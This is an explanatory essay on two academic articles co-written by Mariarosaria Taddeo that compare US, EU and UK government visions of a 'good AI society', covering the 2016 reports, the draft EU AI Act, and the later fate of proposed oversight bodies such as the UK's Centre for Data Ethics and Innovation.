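# US, EU and UK visions of a good AI society: the comparative studies by Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues

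## The three government reports of 2016

In 2016, public bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each issued a first report on how society should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for computer systems that do things people commonly think require intelligence. The pressing cases at the time were driverless cars, drones, medical robots and software that helps officials make decisions about individuals. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who works on digital ethics and the ethics of defence, co-wrote two academic articles that compare what governments want AI to do for society.

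*Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, by Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, compared the three reports of 2016. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it online in 2017 and in print in 2018, so some citations give the later year. In 2021, Huw Roberts and six co-authors, including Taddeo and Floridi, revisited the EU and the US but left out the UK. Taddeo is fourth of five authors on the first article and sixth of seven on the second, so it is safest to treat the views in both as joint ones.

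Around the same time, Taddeo wrote a paper with Floridi on what data ethics is. She also wrote two papers on cyber conflict, which Cath and colleagues cite. One is about what makes information warfare just, and the other is about the risks of using analogies to understand cyber conflict.

The first article's five authors all worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for the study of the internet and society, and at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. The Turing affiliation matters a little because the British report proposed housing a new national body there. Cath and colleagues called the idea of such a body excellent and added a footnote that begins "Disclosure", but the printed footnote is cut off before the disclosure itself.

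### The questions put to each report

The article uses "good AI society" to mean a society in which AI serves explicit social aims that its members share, though it gives no one-sentence definition. To have a vision of such a society in the article's sense, a government needs a plan that connects each party's responsibilities, the way the parties cooperate, and the values they share.

They add a second term, "mature information society", which Floridi coined for a society where people take digital technology for granted in every part of life. People in less mature societies still find it new or surprising. As a society matures, it relies more on AI, so AI has more effect on shared values, but people notice the effect less because the technology has become part of the background. They conclude that a government should not wait for AI to stabilise before deciding what purposes it should serve.

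With this in mind Cath and colleagues put three questions to each report:

1. How does it address the development of a good AI society?
2. What role and responsibility does it give to government, the private sector and the research community in that development?
3. Where might its recommendations need improvement?

Taddeo and colleagues looked only at the first round of reports and left out the official replies and follow-ups. They made an exception for two American companion documents, which they considered integral to the US report.

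### Three kinds of document

The American report came from the executive branch. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. Twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Central Intelligence Agency, had seats on the subcommittee that developed the report. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which manages the council, had first held five public workshops and collected 161 responses to a request for information. The council released a strategic plan for federally funded AI research alongside the report. In December, a team from the Executive Office of the President followed with a study of automation, jobs and the economy.

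Of the three, the US report came closest to a statement of government policy. But Cath and colleagues submitted their article on 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and they doubted that anyone would carry the report's recommendations forward.

The European document had much less standing. The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) was a motion that Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the file, drafted for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament request a proposal. Delvaux's draft was an early stage of such a request. It dealt with civil law, above all who pays when a robot causes damage.

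The committee's final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is dated 27 January 2017. The full Parliament adopted a modified text on 16 February, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). Members kept the main ideas and softened several. Delvaux had called for creating a European agency, but members asked the Commission to consider designating one, according to the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text.

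The British report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, whose backbench members scrutinise the government. It followed an inquiry with 67 written submissions, 12 witnesses and a visit to one company, Google DeepMind. The committee took up the subject after the government failed to produce a requested short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. A select committee can only make recommendations, and the government usually has 60 days to reply. This reply took 96 days and was published on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's page for the *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*.

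Some of the article's dates need correction. Its abstract places all three reports in October 2016, but its main text and the EU draft's title page date that draft to 31 May 2016. Cath and colleagues date the British report to 13 October, but the UK Parliament's entry, which now lists it as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), gives one minute past midnight on 12 October. The American and British reports therefore came out on the same day, more than four months after the European draft. Cath and colleagues thought that the three might have been prepared independently, but the British MPs knew of the other two, since they mention the White House workshops and cite Delvaux's draft.

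These differences limit what the comparison can prove. When White House officials offer no vision of a good society, they have declined to state one on the government's behalf. But a select committee cannot state policy for the government, and Delvaux could ask only for laws within the EU's powers. Cath and colleagues concede that a full vision may not have been the goal of any of the reports, and they note that the British one was a proposal to the government. Reading it as British government policy would be a mistake, because much of it is criticism of the government.

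### What the Americans proposed

Cath and colleagues see innovation as the unifying theme of the American report. The National Science and Technology Council expected AI to improve health care, transport and government, and it wanted regulators to begin with the rules they already had. It said that when a product such as a car uses AI, regulators should consider both the risks the AI removes and those it adds. If existing rules cover the risk, regulators should then ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. If the regulatory response could raise costs or slow useful inventions, policymakers should seek to lower the burden without harming safety or fair competition.

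The council used the Department of Transportation as its example. The department was building its own expertise, creating test beds for self-driving cars and drones, and developing performance-based rules that would allow more uses as evidence of safety accumulated. Most people who answered the request for information also thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable at that stage. Cath and colleagues summarise the approach as letting "a thousand flowers" bloom, a phrase from a *Wired* article about Obama, not from the report.

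The council relied more on public money than on new rules. It recommended that the federal government prioritize basic and long-term research, which companies are unlikely to pay for, and that agencies release more data for training AI systems. Some of its 23 recommendations concerned fairness. The council said that federal agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals should take extra care to check that the systems work and treat people fairly, and that agencies that fund state and local governments should review their grant terms for the same purpose.

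White House economists expected automation to hit lower-wage jobs hardest and warned that it could widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. The December study recommended investing in AI, educating and training people for future jobs, and helping workers in transition.

### What the European draft proposed

Delvaux's draft made the most far-reaching legal proposals of the three reports and had the narrowest subject. It concerned "smart autonomous robots", machines that gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt to their surroundings and have a physical body. Unlike the other two reports, it therefore excluded software without a body.

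The draft combined hard law (binding rules that courts can enforce) with soft law (guidelines, codes and standards that no one is legally required to follow).

Delvaux wanted the Commission to propose hard law in the form of a directive, which member states must put into effect through their own legislation. The directive would impose strict liability for damage by smart robots, so an injured person would have to prove the damage and the causal link to the robot's behaviour, but not that anyone was at fault. Once the responsible parties were identified, each one's share of liability would depend on the instructions they had given the robot and on its autonomy. A robot's greater ability to learn or act for itself would reduce the other parties' liability, while longer training would increase the liability of its "teacher". Producers would have to insure their robots, and a fund would compensate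 victims where no insurance applied.

The draft's best-known idea was a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Delvaux listed it only as one option for the Commission to examine, and the adopted resolution made it a possibility for the long run.

An EU agency for robotics and AI would run a Union-wide register of advanced robots. Regulators and outside technical and ethical experts would staff the agency. They would follow developments, identify good practice and recommend rules where needed. Cath and colleagues write that the agency would report each year to the Commission, but in the European Parliament's draft both the agency and the Commission report to Parliament.

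Delvaux also worried about work and the tax base. Companies would have to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by replacing staff, and what share of revenue came from robotics and AI. The draft raises a possible need for company reporting for tax and social security purposes, which is more cautious than Cath and colleagues' claim that it considers a new tax. Delvaux asked member states to seriously consider a general basic income.

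The soft-law part was a Charter on Robotics, with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users. Engineers should respect human dignity, privacy and safety, and designers should build in kill switches and make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions. The Commission should take the charter's principles into account when proposing laws on robotics, so the non-binding charter would have had some influence on legislation.

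### What the British committee proposed

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. Witnesses had argued for both governance and restraint. The trade body techUK, for example, called governance frameworks vital but warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation. Cath and colleagues describe the committee's approach as light-touch regulation, close to the American position.

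The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Turing Institute. It would set out principles for developing and using AI, advise the government on any regulation needed, and run a programme of public dialogue. Its members would include computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers, along with people from industry, non-governmental organisations and the public. The MPs wanted it to work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the committee had recommended earlier and the government was already setting up at the same institute.

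The MPs found no consensus on employment. One Oxford study they cited put 35% of UK jobs at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, while other witnesses expected new jobs to make up for those lost. The witnesses did agree on skills. The government had still not published the Digital Strategy it had promised for January 2016, so the committee told it to publish the strategy without delay and to make education and training flexible enough for people to retrain throughout their lives. The committee also pressed for a leadership council for robotics, which ministers had promised in March 2015 and never set up.

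### Superintelligence and weapons

The three reports differ on machines that might surpass people, a subject Cath and colleagues do not discuss. The National Science and Technology Council held that general AI, able to match a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It argued that worries about superintelligence should therefore have little effect on current policy, since the right measures for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. Delvaux was more alarmed, warning in her draft that AI could overtake human intellect within a few decades and, without preparation, threaten people's control over it and even their survival. The British MPs recorded the disagreement and took no side.

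Autonomous weapons, the subject closest to Taddeo's work on defence, appear in the American and British reports; the European draft covers civil uses. The Americans wanted a single government-wide policy consistent with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported a similar position, which the British government had stated at a UN meeting in November 2015. It also reported that one witness, the campaign group Article 36, wanted the government to explain more fully how humans would stay in control. Cath and colleagues quote the government's statement on humanitarian law but attribute the position to the committee. They also attribute Article 36's suggestion to the committee, and say that it went a little further than the Americans in making it.

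## The 2018 article: what the reports lacked and what the authors proposed

Cath and colleagues thought that each of the three reports dealt well with particular issues, such as jobs, education and bias. But they complained that no report combined this work into a long-term plan connecting responsibilities, cooperation and shared values.

Each report divided up responsibility for AI and named some values. White House officials expected government and private industry to lead cooperation on AI. Delvaux gave that role to the European Commission and a new agency, and the British MPs gave it to the government and a standing commission. The White House officials wrote of the public good, fairness and safety, Delvaux of "intrinsically European and humanistic values", and the MPs of "socially beneficial" AI. But none worked out how the values should shape the division of responsibility, or what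 kind of society the arrangement was meant to produce. Cath and colleagues wanted "a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics".

They expected that if governments were unwilling or unable to decide what a good AI society is, the private sector, sometimes with academics, would set the standard in practice. The article calls this understandable, because company research drives AI and companies had led the discussion of its uses for a decade. But it also calls this unacceptable, because governments have a democratic mandate and must answer for their decisions, while companies and universities do not answer to the public in the same way and have no duty to plan for a fair sharing of AI's benefits.

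Cath and colleagues approve of ethics training for engineers and ethical education for the public, but they warn that governments can use both to shift responsibility to companies and citizens. They see this risk in all three reports.

### The American report

Cath and colleagues objected mainly to how much the American report left to industry. They welcomed the Partnership on AI, which technology companies launched in September 2016, as a sign that companies were starting to take ethical questions seriously. But they argued that self-regulation tends to favour industry's goals over everyone else's. They acknowledged that White House officials never mentioned such partnerships, so they were criticising the American habit of relying on industry to regulate itself as much as the report.

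White House officials treated transparency as the answer to many problems of fairness and accountability. They meant openness about data and algorithms, and the potential for some explanation of a system's decisions. Cath and colleagues called this an excellent step but found no specific methods in the report for achieving it, apart from voluntary industry standards and more research. This was partly because researchers had not yet developed suitable methods. According to the research plan that accompanied the report, deep learning is opaque to its users, while methods with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, are generally less accurate.

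They could have said more about institutions, though. Cath and colleagues cite scholars who wanted a new federal body to advise on robotics, a step that did not depend on a technical breakthrough. They also point out that the report called for unbiased data sets without settling who has the authority to declare one unbiased.

Taddeo and her colleagues accused the White House of regulating AI by fitting "new round pegs into old square holes". They said the challenges of fairness, social equity and accountability needed a bolder approach, but they did not work through a case in which existing rules for cars or aircraft had failed. They had better support for their point that the economic study's advice on education and safety nets was not closely tailored to AI. White House economists themselves wrote that many of their recommendations were important regardless of automation.

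The treatment of autonomous weapons is weaker. White House officials wanted a policy consistent with international humanitarian law. Cath and colleagues found this position less than fully satisfactory, but most of their reasoning concerns cyber conflict. They argue, citing two papers by Taddeo, that past solutions will not keep societies secure or prevent escalation. For example, they say Cold War deterrence strategies work badly in cyber conflicts that involve AI. That may be right, but a weapon that picks its own human targets raises different problems, and they do not identify anything that humanitarian law fails to cover.

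Cath and colleagues also found much to praise in the American work. The US report was the only one backed by a detailed research strategy, and they liked the public workshops and the attention to diversity in the AI workforce. They thought the companion documents came closer to a vision than the main report did, although the research plan set objectives only for federally funded research. Overall, they judged that officials had fitted AI into existing national priorities when they could have used it as a reason to revisit those priorities.

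### The European draft

Delvaux's draft treated AI as a component that makes robots autonomous. It would therefore not have covered a program that assesses loan applications, however much the program affected people's lives. Cath and colleagues note that this choice had political and legal consequences, but they do not say what those were.

Cath and colleagues were more concerned about the draft's ethical principles. Delvaux listed beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and autonomy, along with principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights such as human dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. She did not list accountability or transparency. Cath and colleagues accepted that a draft about civil liability was implicitly about accountability, and that the proposed licence for designers required robots' behaviour to be traceable and explainable, but they still called the omission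 a missed opportunity.

Cath and colleagues made a more technical criticism of Delvaux's proposal for uniform EU criteria on where people may experiment with robots, for example on public roads. They objected that she left open whether these criteria should be traditional law or softer rules and design constraints. They also objected that she did not distinguish between primary rules, which govern how people behave, and secondary rules, which govern how a legal system makes and changes its primary rules. The distinction matters for a fast-moving technology because someone needs the power to revise the rules as tests produce results. Cath and colleagues wanted both matters settled before real-world testing went ahead.

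Cath and colleagues praised Europe for the proposed agency, the mix of hard and soft law, and the call for research funding. They especially welcomed the Charter on Robotics because it made policymakers responsible for long-term planning, which other proposals left to companies and academics. This praise is slightly at odds with their conclusion that none of the reports had a long-term strategy, but they probably meant that Delvaux had decided who should write a strategy without providing one.

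### The British report

Cath and colleagues also applied their criticism of American light-touch regulation to the British report. They thought the MPs relied on unstated assumptions about the free market, a complaint they made about all three reports.

They also noticed that the MPs seemed to have visited only one AI company, DeepMind, which gave an impression of special preference. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded only that visit, on 6 June 2016, when three members met two of the company's co-founders. But the committee also took oral evidence from Microsoft and ABB Robotics, so other companies had a chance to persuade it too.

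Another criticism was that the MPs offered no strategic plan, based on research funding or anything else, for following up their recommendations. This is only partly fair, because the MPs had asked the government to produce a national strategy for robotics and autonomous systems that clearly set out its ambitions and financial support. A select committee has no research budget of its own, so it could do little more than request such a strategy.

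Cath and colleagues argued that retraining people, or using welfare payments to spread the costs of unemployment, is probably aimless until a government knows what role it wants AI to play. This seems too strong, because a worker who loses a job to automation needs income and new skills whether or not the government has settled on a vision.

Their most practical suggestion was to merge the proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence with the Council of Data Ethics, because they thought close coordination would not be enough. They argued that hardware, software and data form a single system, so separate bodies would miss problems that involve both AI and data. For example, an algorithm may be biased because of its training data, and a sound algorithm may produce biased data that makes another application unfair.

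They praised the MPs for pointing the government to the safeguards against automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They thought this more concrete than anything on transparency in the American report. They most liked the idea of the proposed commission, with its programme of public debate, provided that government, industry and researchers would rely on its advice.

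### An international council and human dignity

The article ends with a two-part proposal. Cath and colleagues first recommend an international process of research and consultation that brings together governments, companies, civil society and researchers, and leads to a permanent Council on AI and Data Ethics. Governments could organise the process because they have a democratic mandate, but the council would be independent. Everyone affected by AI would contribute on equal terms as the technology changed.

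The council's first job would be foresight, which means describing the future that society would like AI to help bring about. It would also advise governments and companies on how to design their strategies. As a precedent, Cath and colleagues point to the bodies that set internet standards, which work from the bottom up with many kinds of participants. The comparison is limited because engineers who disagree about an internet standard can at least test whether two machines communicate, while no similar test exists for competing ideas of a good society.

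The article also proposes human dignity as the guiding concept. The authors worry that people will adapt themselves to inflexible technology, follow its predictions into bubbles of their own making, or get stuck in a generic category that a system has assigned them. In each case, a person ends up serving the technology. The authors argue that starting from dignity should make it easier to see how responsibility, cooperation and values fit together.

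They acknowledge the standard objection that dignity is an empty word that different people fill with different meanings, and they concede that it does not automatically mean the same thing to everyone. They answer by tying the word to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the GDPR, which they read as implicitly assuming it. Dignity in this sense already has an established place in ethics, law and politics.

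That partly answers the objection. It shows that governments have accepted the word "dignity", but not that they agree on what dignity requires when, say, a hospital wants to use patients' data to train a diagnostic system. Two of the three documents are also EU law, which does not bind the United States. Delvaux had already put human dignity among her guiding principles, yet Cath and colleagues still found no full vision in her draft. They could reply that she included dignity in a long list and did not base the rest on it. But they do not show how to do that, since they never use the concept to settle any of the issues they raise about liability, jobs or weapons.

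### How well the argument holds up

Cath and colleagues concede that the reports may never have aimed at a full vision. If so, its absence reflects the choice of documents more than what governments were thinking. They add in a footnote that the EU lacked the other two governments' flexibility to propose a general approach to AI. The conclusion that a government lacked a full vision is strongest for the United States, because its report came from the executive.

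The five authors, all academics, also ask for a vision without supplying one. They call the underlying question, what the "human project" should be for the century's mature information societies, too momentous for a comparative study. Leaving it open is consistent with their earlier argument that academics should not decide what a good society is. But they never describe a document that would have passed their test, so it is hard to tell how closely a government must connect its values to its institutions before it counts as having a vision.

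The authors had a conflict of interest over the British commission, because their own Alan Turing Institute stood to gain from it. Their cut-off footnote was probably meant to disclose this. The institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to the MPs in October 2016 that it would welcome the chance to lead the creation of the commission, according to Tech Monitor. Floridi also chaired the institute's Data Ethics Group, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi to chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group*. The commission could still be a good idea, and the MPs had proposed it themselves, but the article is not a disinterested endorsement.

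### What became of the three proposed bodies

The EU did not create the agency for robotics and AI that Delvaux proposed. The nearest thing to it is the European AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. The office is less independent than her agency would have been, because it is part of the Commission, but it has more power, because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act, while her agency would have been mainly advisory. Much of the office's work concerns general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which her draft did not cover because it is software without a body.

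The British government had already rejected the idea of a commission at the Turing Institute when Cath and colleagues submitted their article. In its January 2017 reply, the government pointed to work by two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy. A later Science and Technology Committee was not satisfied, and observed in a May 2018 report that the academies had set out principles for data protection but had not addressed algorithms more generally.

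By then ministers had announced a body of their own, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), with £9 million of funding. It covered both data and AI, as Cath and colleagues had wanted. Ministers also promised to give it a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would establish it and define its role. In its June 2018 consultation, the government called this "critical in building the Centre's long term capacity, independence and authority".

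That November, ministers repeated the promise in the UK government's response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). In the meantime, the CDEI would only advise. Its chair answered to the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, who also had to agree its work programme each year. The board included Floridi and Adrian Weller, who both held posts at the Turing Institute, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Two data ethics bodies announce board members and remit*. Floridi therefore helped to run the British body that came closest to the commission he and his co-authors had praised in the article.

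The CDEI never got its statutory footing. In September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) that the government had no plans for one "at this time". The centre's primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". The 2018 committee had wanted the CDEI to report to Parliament every year, but Whittingdale ruled out any reporting separate from that of its department.

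Two years later the government closed the advisory board without a public announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. A former member said the board had initially assumed the CDEI would move out of government or become an arm's-length body. The member also complained that public bodies had not widely adopted the CDEI's standard for disclosing their use of algorithms. The department replied that the members had fixed terms and it now drew on a broader group of experts.

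In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which the government described as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department divided the unit's work among several teams in January 2025, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). That October the minister Ian Murray said the unit had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate", in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

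Cath and colleagues wrote that the commission's success would depend on whether others relied on its advice. The CDEI's history suggests that legal independence matters at least as much, because ministers could change its purpose, drop its board and break it up without an Act of Parliament.

Nobody has created the international council that the article proposed. The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the EU launched in 2020, brought together experts from companies, universities and civil society. But its members were governments, so the other participants did not have equal status. In 2024 it joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

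The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The panel comes closer to the independence that Cath and colleagues wanted, but it is meant to assess evidence without prescribing policy, whereas their council would have started by describing a desirable future. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling on countries to develop a global framework to manage the risks of AI.

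## The 2021 article: why the authors judged the EU's approach better than the US's

Taddeo and Floridi returned to the subject with five new co-authors in *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021). By then, more than 60 countries had released AI policy documents. Cath and colleagues had not found a vision of a good AI society in any of the 2016 reports, but the 2021 team found that the EU and the US had each developed one. They therefore asked which vision was more ethically desirable, judging both its aims and how far the government was likely to achieve them. They also asked whether the EU and the US could cooperate deeply on governing AI.

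They left out the UK, although it had also published new policies, because comparing two cases allowed more depth than comparing three. They also thought the EU and the US had far more influence over AI governance than anyone else except China, which they had covered in other articles. The EU and the US profess many of the same values, such as representative democracy and the rule of law, and many people were calling on them to work together against China.

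### How they justified a ranking

People disagree about what a good society is, so Roberts and colleagues use ethical pluralism to justify ranking two visions of one. On this view, many visions can be valid, provided each rests on values that people find desirable both nationally and internationally. They say these values are likely to include democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and environmental protection. As a sign of wide agreement on environmental protection, they cite the Paris Agreement on climate change, which 196 parties adopted. They reject both absolutism, the view that only one vision is valid, and extreme relativism, the view that nobody can justifiably say anything of substance about the merits of different visions.

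Taddeo and her colleagues compare visions of a good AI society to electrical plugs. Homes around the world use 15 types, but all the types share some essential functions, so adapters can connect them. Similarly, two societies can both value privacy but protect it differently or give it a different priority.

This kind of pluralism can rule out a vision that ignores human rights, but it cannot rank two visions that both accept the core values. Roberts and colleagues recognise this and say they also rely on moral reasoning from their own ethical perspectives, but they never set out those perspectives or say how much weight they give each value. The plug analogy doesn't help, because nobody needs to decide which plug is morally better. Someone who accepts all five values but cares more about economic freedom could rank the visions differently, and the article gives no clear way to settle the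 disagreement.

### The European vision

In April 2018 the European Commission published a Communication, a policy paper without legal force, that set three priorities:

1. Strengthen the EU's technological and industrial capacity.
2. Prepare for social and economic change, for example by modernising education.
3. Create a legal and ethical framework in line with EU values.

That June the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 members to help carry this out. In 2019 the group published voluntary ethics guidelines, with a checklist for developers. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

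The Commission proposed binding rules in its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft was risk-based, with greater duties for more dangerous uses of AI.

| Risk level | Examples | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation | Ban the system |
| High | Safety-critical components, systems that threaten fundamental rights | Require checks on matters such as data, human oversight and security |
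| Limited | Systems that interact with people, deepfakes | Require transparency |
| Minimal | Everything else | Encourage voluntary codes of conduct |

Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of global annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%*.

These policies answered two complaints from the first article, since they covered software without a body and made accountability and transparency explicit requirements. Roberts and colleagues called the vision coherent. But they found gaps in it:

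- The Commission encouraged the use of AI to protect the environment but did not address the greenhouse gas emissions from training AI models.
- It proposed no right to group privacy, which would protect people whom a system sorts into a group even if it identifies none of them individually.
- It concentrated on harm to individuals and gave little thought to systemic risk. For example, the draft dealt with recommender systems (software that chooses what to show a user) that manipulate one person, but not with the way they might polarise public debate.
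- It had no developed position on military AI. The draft excluded the subject, although several member states' armed forces were already working on it.

They also worried that the ban on manipulation was broad enough to outlaw ordinary recommender systems, which they thought would be disproportionate.

Roberts and colleagues expected the EU to struggle to put its vision into practice. Finland ranked 55 places above Croatia in an index of governments' readiness for AI, and most countries in eastern and southern Europe had no AI strategy. Most providers of high-risk systems would also assess their own compliance. Many would probably follow technical standards written by European standards bodies, leaving those bodies to interpret rules that involve value judgements. Roberts and colleagues objected that interest groups find it hard to help write such standards. They also cited a survey that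 found more than half of small companies were not complying with the GDPR in 2019.

The draft would also affect companies outside Europe, because it covered any company that sold AI systems in the EU or whose systems produced output used there. Roberts and colleagues thought this could lead to a "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because companies and governments find it easier to adopt them than to diverge. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, told Fortune (2021) that the Commission wanted this global impact.

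They connected this to "digital sovereignty", the EU's loosely defined aim of controlling its own digital future, chiefly by depending less on American and Chinese companies. They criticised EU institutions for not making clear whom they wanted independence from, or how far the EU could act alone.

### The American vision

Donald Trump's administration first said it did not intend to write a national AI plan. After criticism, it partly changed its position in February 2019 with an executive order, the American AI Initiative. The order promoted research, technical standards, worker training, public trust and open foreign markets for American AI companies.

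In November 2020 the White House gave federal agencies ten principles to follow when they considered regulating private companies' use of AI. These included fairness, transparency, safety and public participation, but also flexibility and maximising net benefits. Roberts and colleagues thought the White House's emphasis on avoiding overregulation would discourage agencies from introducing rigorous rules. In January 2021 the National AI Initiative Act put much of this programme into law. It created a federal AI office, an expert advisory committee and a subcommittee on law enforcement, but research and competitiveness remained the priorities.

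Roberts and colleagues called the US approach laissez-faire because it left AI mainly to markets, industry self-regulation and existing law. They warned that it allowed "ethics washing", in which companies adopt superficial ethical measures to appear responsible. Companies could also choose whichever ethical framework justified what they had already done, or use talk of ethics to delay regulation. To show the limits of self-regulation, they cited Google's firing of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In *The EU and the US*, a blog post about the article, Roberts and Floridi (2021) acknowledged that accounts of the reason for the firings differ, but they blamed Google's attempt to censor research that touched on its business model.

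The US was much more hands-on abroad. It used trade deals and diplomatic pressure to oppose laws that keep data within a country's borders, and it restricted exports of some AI products to China. Roberts and colleagues doubted that export controls would secure a lasting lead, because they might speed up China's efforts to develop its own technology. Huawei, for example, was working on a chip plant that would not use American technology. They admitted that the evidence of Chinese progress on chips was mixed.

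The administration wanted international cooperation on AI to be consistent with "American values", but it never settled what these were. Its AI website counted privacy among them, while the executive order listed privacy separately. Roberts and colleagues thought this made the American vision less coherent than the European one.

Roberts and colleagues found another tension in US policy on military AI. The US principles of February 2020 said that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but officials also presented AI as essential for staying ahead of adversaries. Roberts and colleagues feared that the pursuit of superiority could lead to weapons without meaningful human control, and they saw this risk in Golden Horde, an air force programme for swarming munitions. Still, the US had published principles for military AI, while the EU had barely begun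 to develop its own.

### Facial recognition under each system

The draft AI Act would generally have banned police from scanning the faces of people crossing a public square and matching them against a watch list. The Commission official Kilian Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, listed this as one of four prohibited practices, along with harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups, and social scoring by public authorities.

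But the draft made exceptions for finding missing children, responding to terrorist threats and, with a judge's prior approval, pursuing serious crimes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, was disappointed that the draft did not include a complete moratorium, which 40 members of the European Parliament had requested. The ban also applied only to real-time use by police. It would not have stopped police from searching recorded footage later, or shops from scanning customers, although other rules, including data protection law, could have restricted both.

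In the US, rules on facial recognition varied by city. San Francisco imposed a moratorium on government use in 2019, and Portland banned private companies from using it. Other cities had no such rules, there was no equivalent federal law, and the local measures did not bind federal agencies. White House officials had criticised states that considered bans.

Roberts and colleagues welcomed the city measures but used them to show how uneven American protection was. The example also complicates their verdict, because Portland's law already protected shoppers from private facial recognition, which the ban in the EU's draft Act would not have done even if passed. The EU's advantage was that it would set the same minimum across all member states, though Zulehner (2024) found that the ban in the Act as adopted is less strict than it first appears. Roberts and colleagues were right to expect more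 fragmentation in the US, where the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026).

### The verdict

Roberts and colleagues conclude that the EU's domestic approach to AI is "ethically superior". They argue that the EU put individual citizens first while the US put national competitiveness first, and that the AI Act would add a way to enforce citizens' rights. They expected enforcement to be imperfect but good enough to penalise the worst offenders. They thought the American approach might preserve free-market principles while sacrificing other values, including rights in the US Constitution.

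They also thought deep transatlantic cooperation was unlikely, despite some good signs. The EU and US both supported the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and had joined the Global Partnership on AI, and President Joe Biden had promised a return to multilateralism. But the two sides could agree on a principle such as privacy and still disagree about what it required. In July 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Privacy Shield, a framework for sending personal data to the US, did not protect Europeans' data adequately.

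The EU and the US also had conflicting economic aims. The EU wanted digital sovereignty largely to curb American technology companies, while the US wanted foreign markets open to them. Roberts and colleagues thought worsening relations with China might still bring the two sides together, especially on defence.

### Objections to the verdict

Roberts and colleagues concede that European rules may protect rights at the expense of innovation, a criticism they attribute to Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They reply that clear regulation could encourage ethical innovation "if enacted properly". Their only citation for this is a 1995 article by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that well-designed environmental regulation can prompt companies to innovate.

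That reply is weak because it suggests only that regulation need not hurt innovation, not that this draft would avoid doing so. Roberts and colleagues themselves thought the draft's very broad definition of AI might affect innovation. Innovation also matters to their ethical argument, because they say Europe needs strong technology companies of its own to develop AI in line with its values. They point to the trouble European countries had with contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the AI Act held those companies back, it would undermine the vision it was supposed to put into practice. The assumption that less regulation produces more innovation was not well established either, and former Obama administration advisers had questioned it.

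Another problem is that much of the case for the EU's approach rested on a draft. The Act still needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. Roberts and colleagues submitted their article on 19 May 2021, four weeks after the Commission published its proposal. They acknowledged that the legislative process could take more than two years and change the text. Roberts and Floridi added that American technology companies would probably lobby to weaken the Act. By 29 November, 17 days after the article appeared, member states were considering a compromise version, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021).

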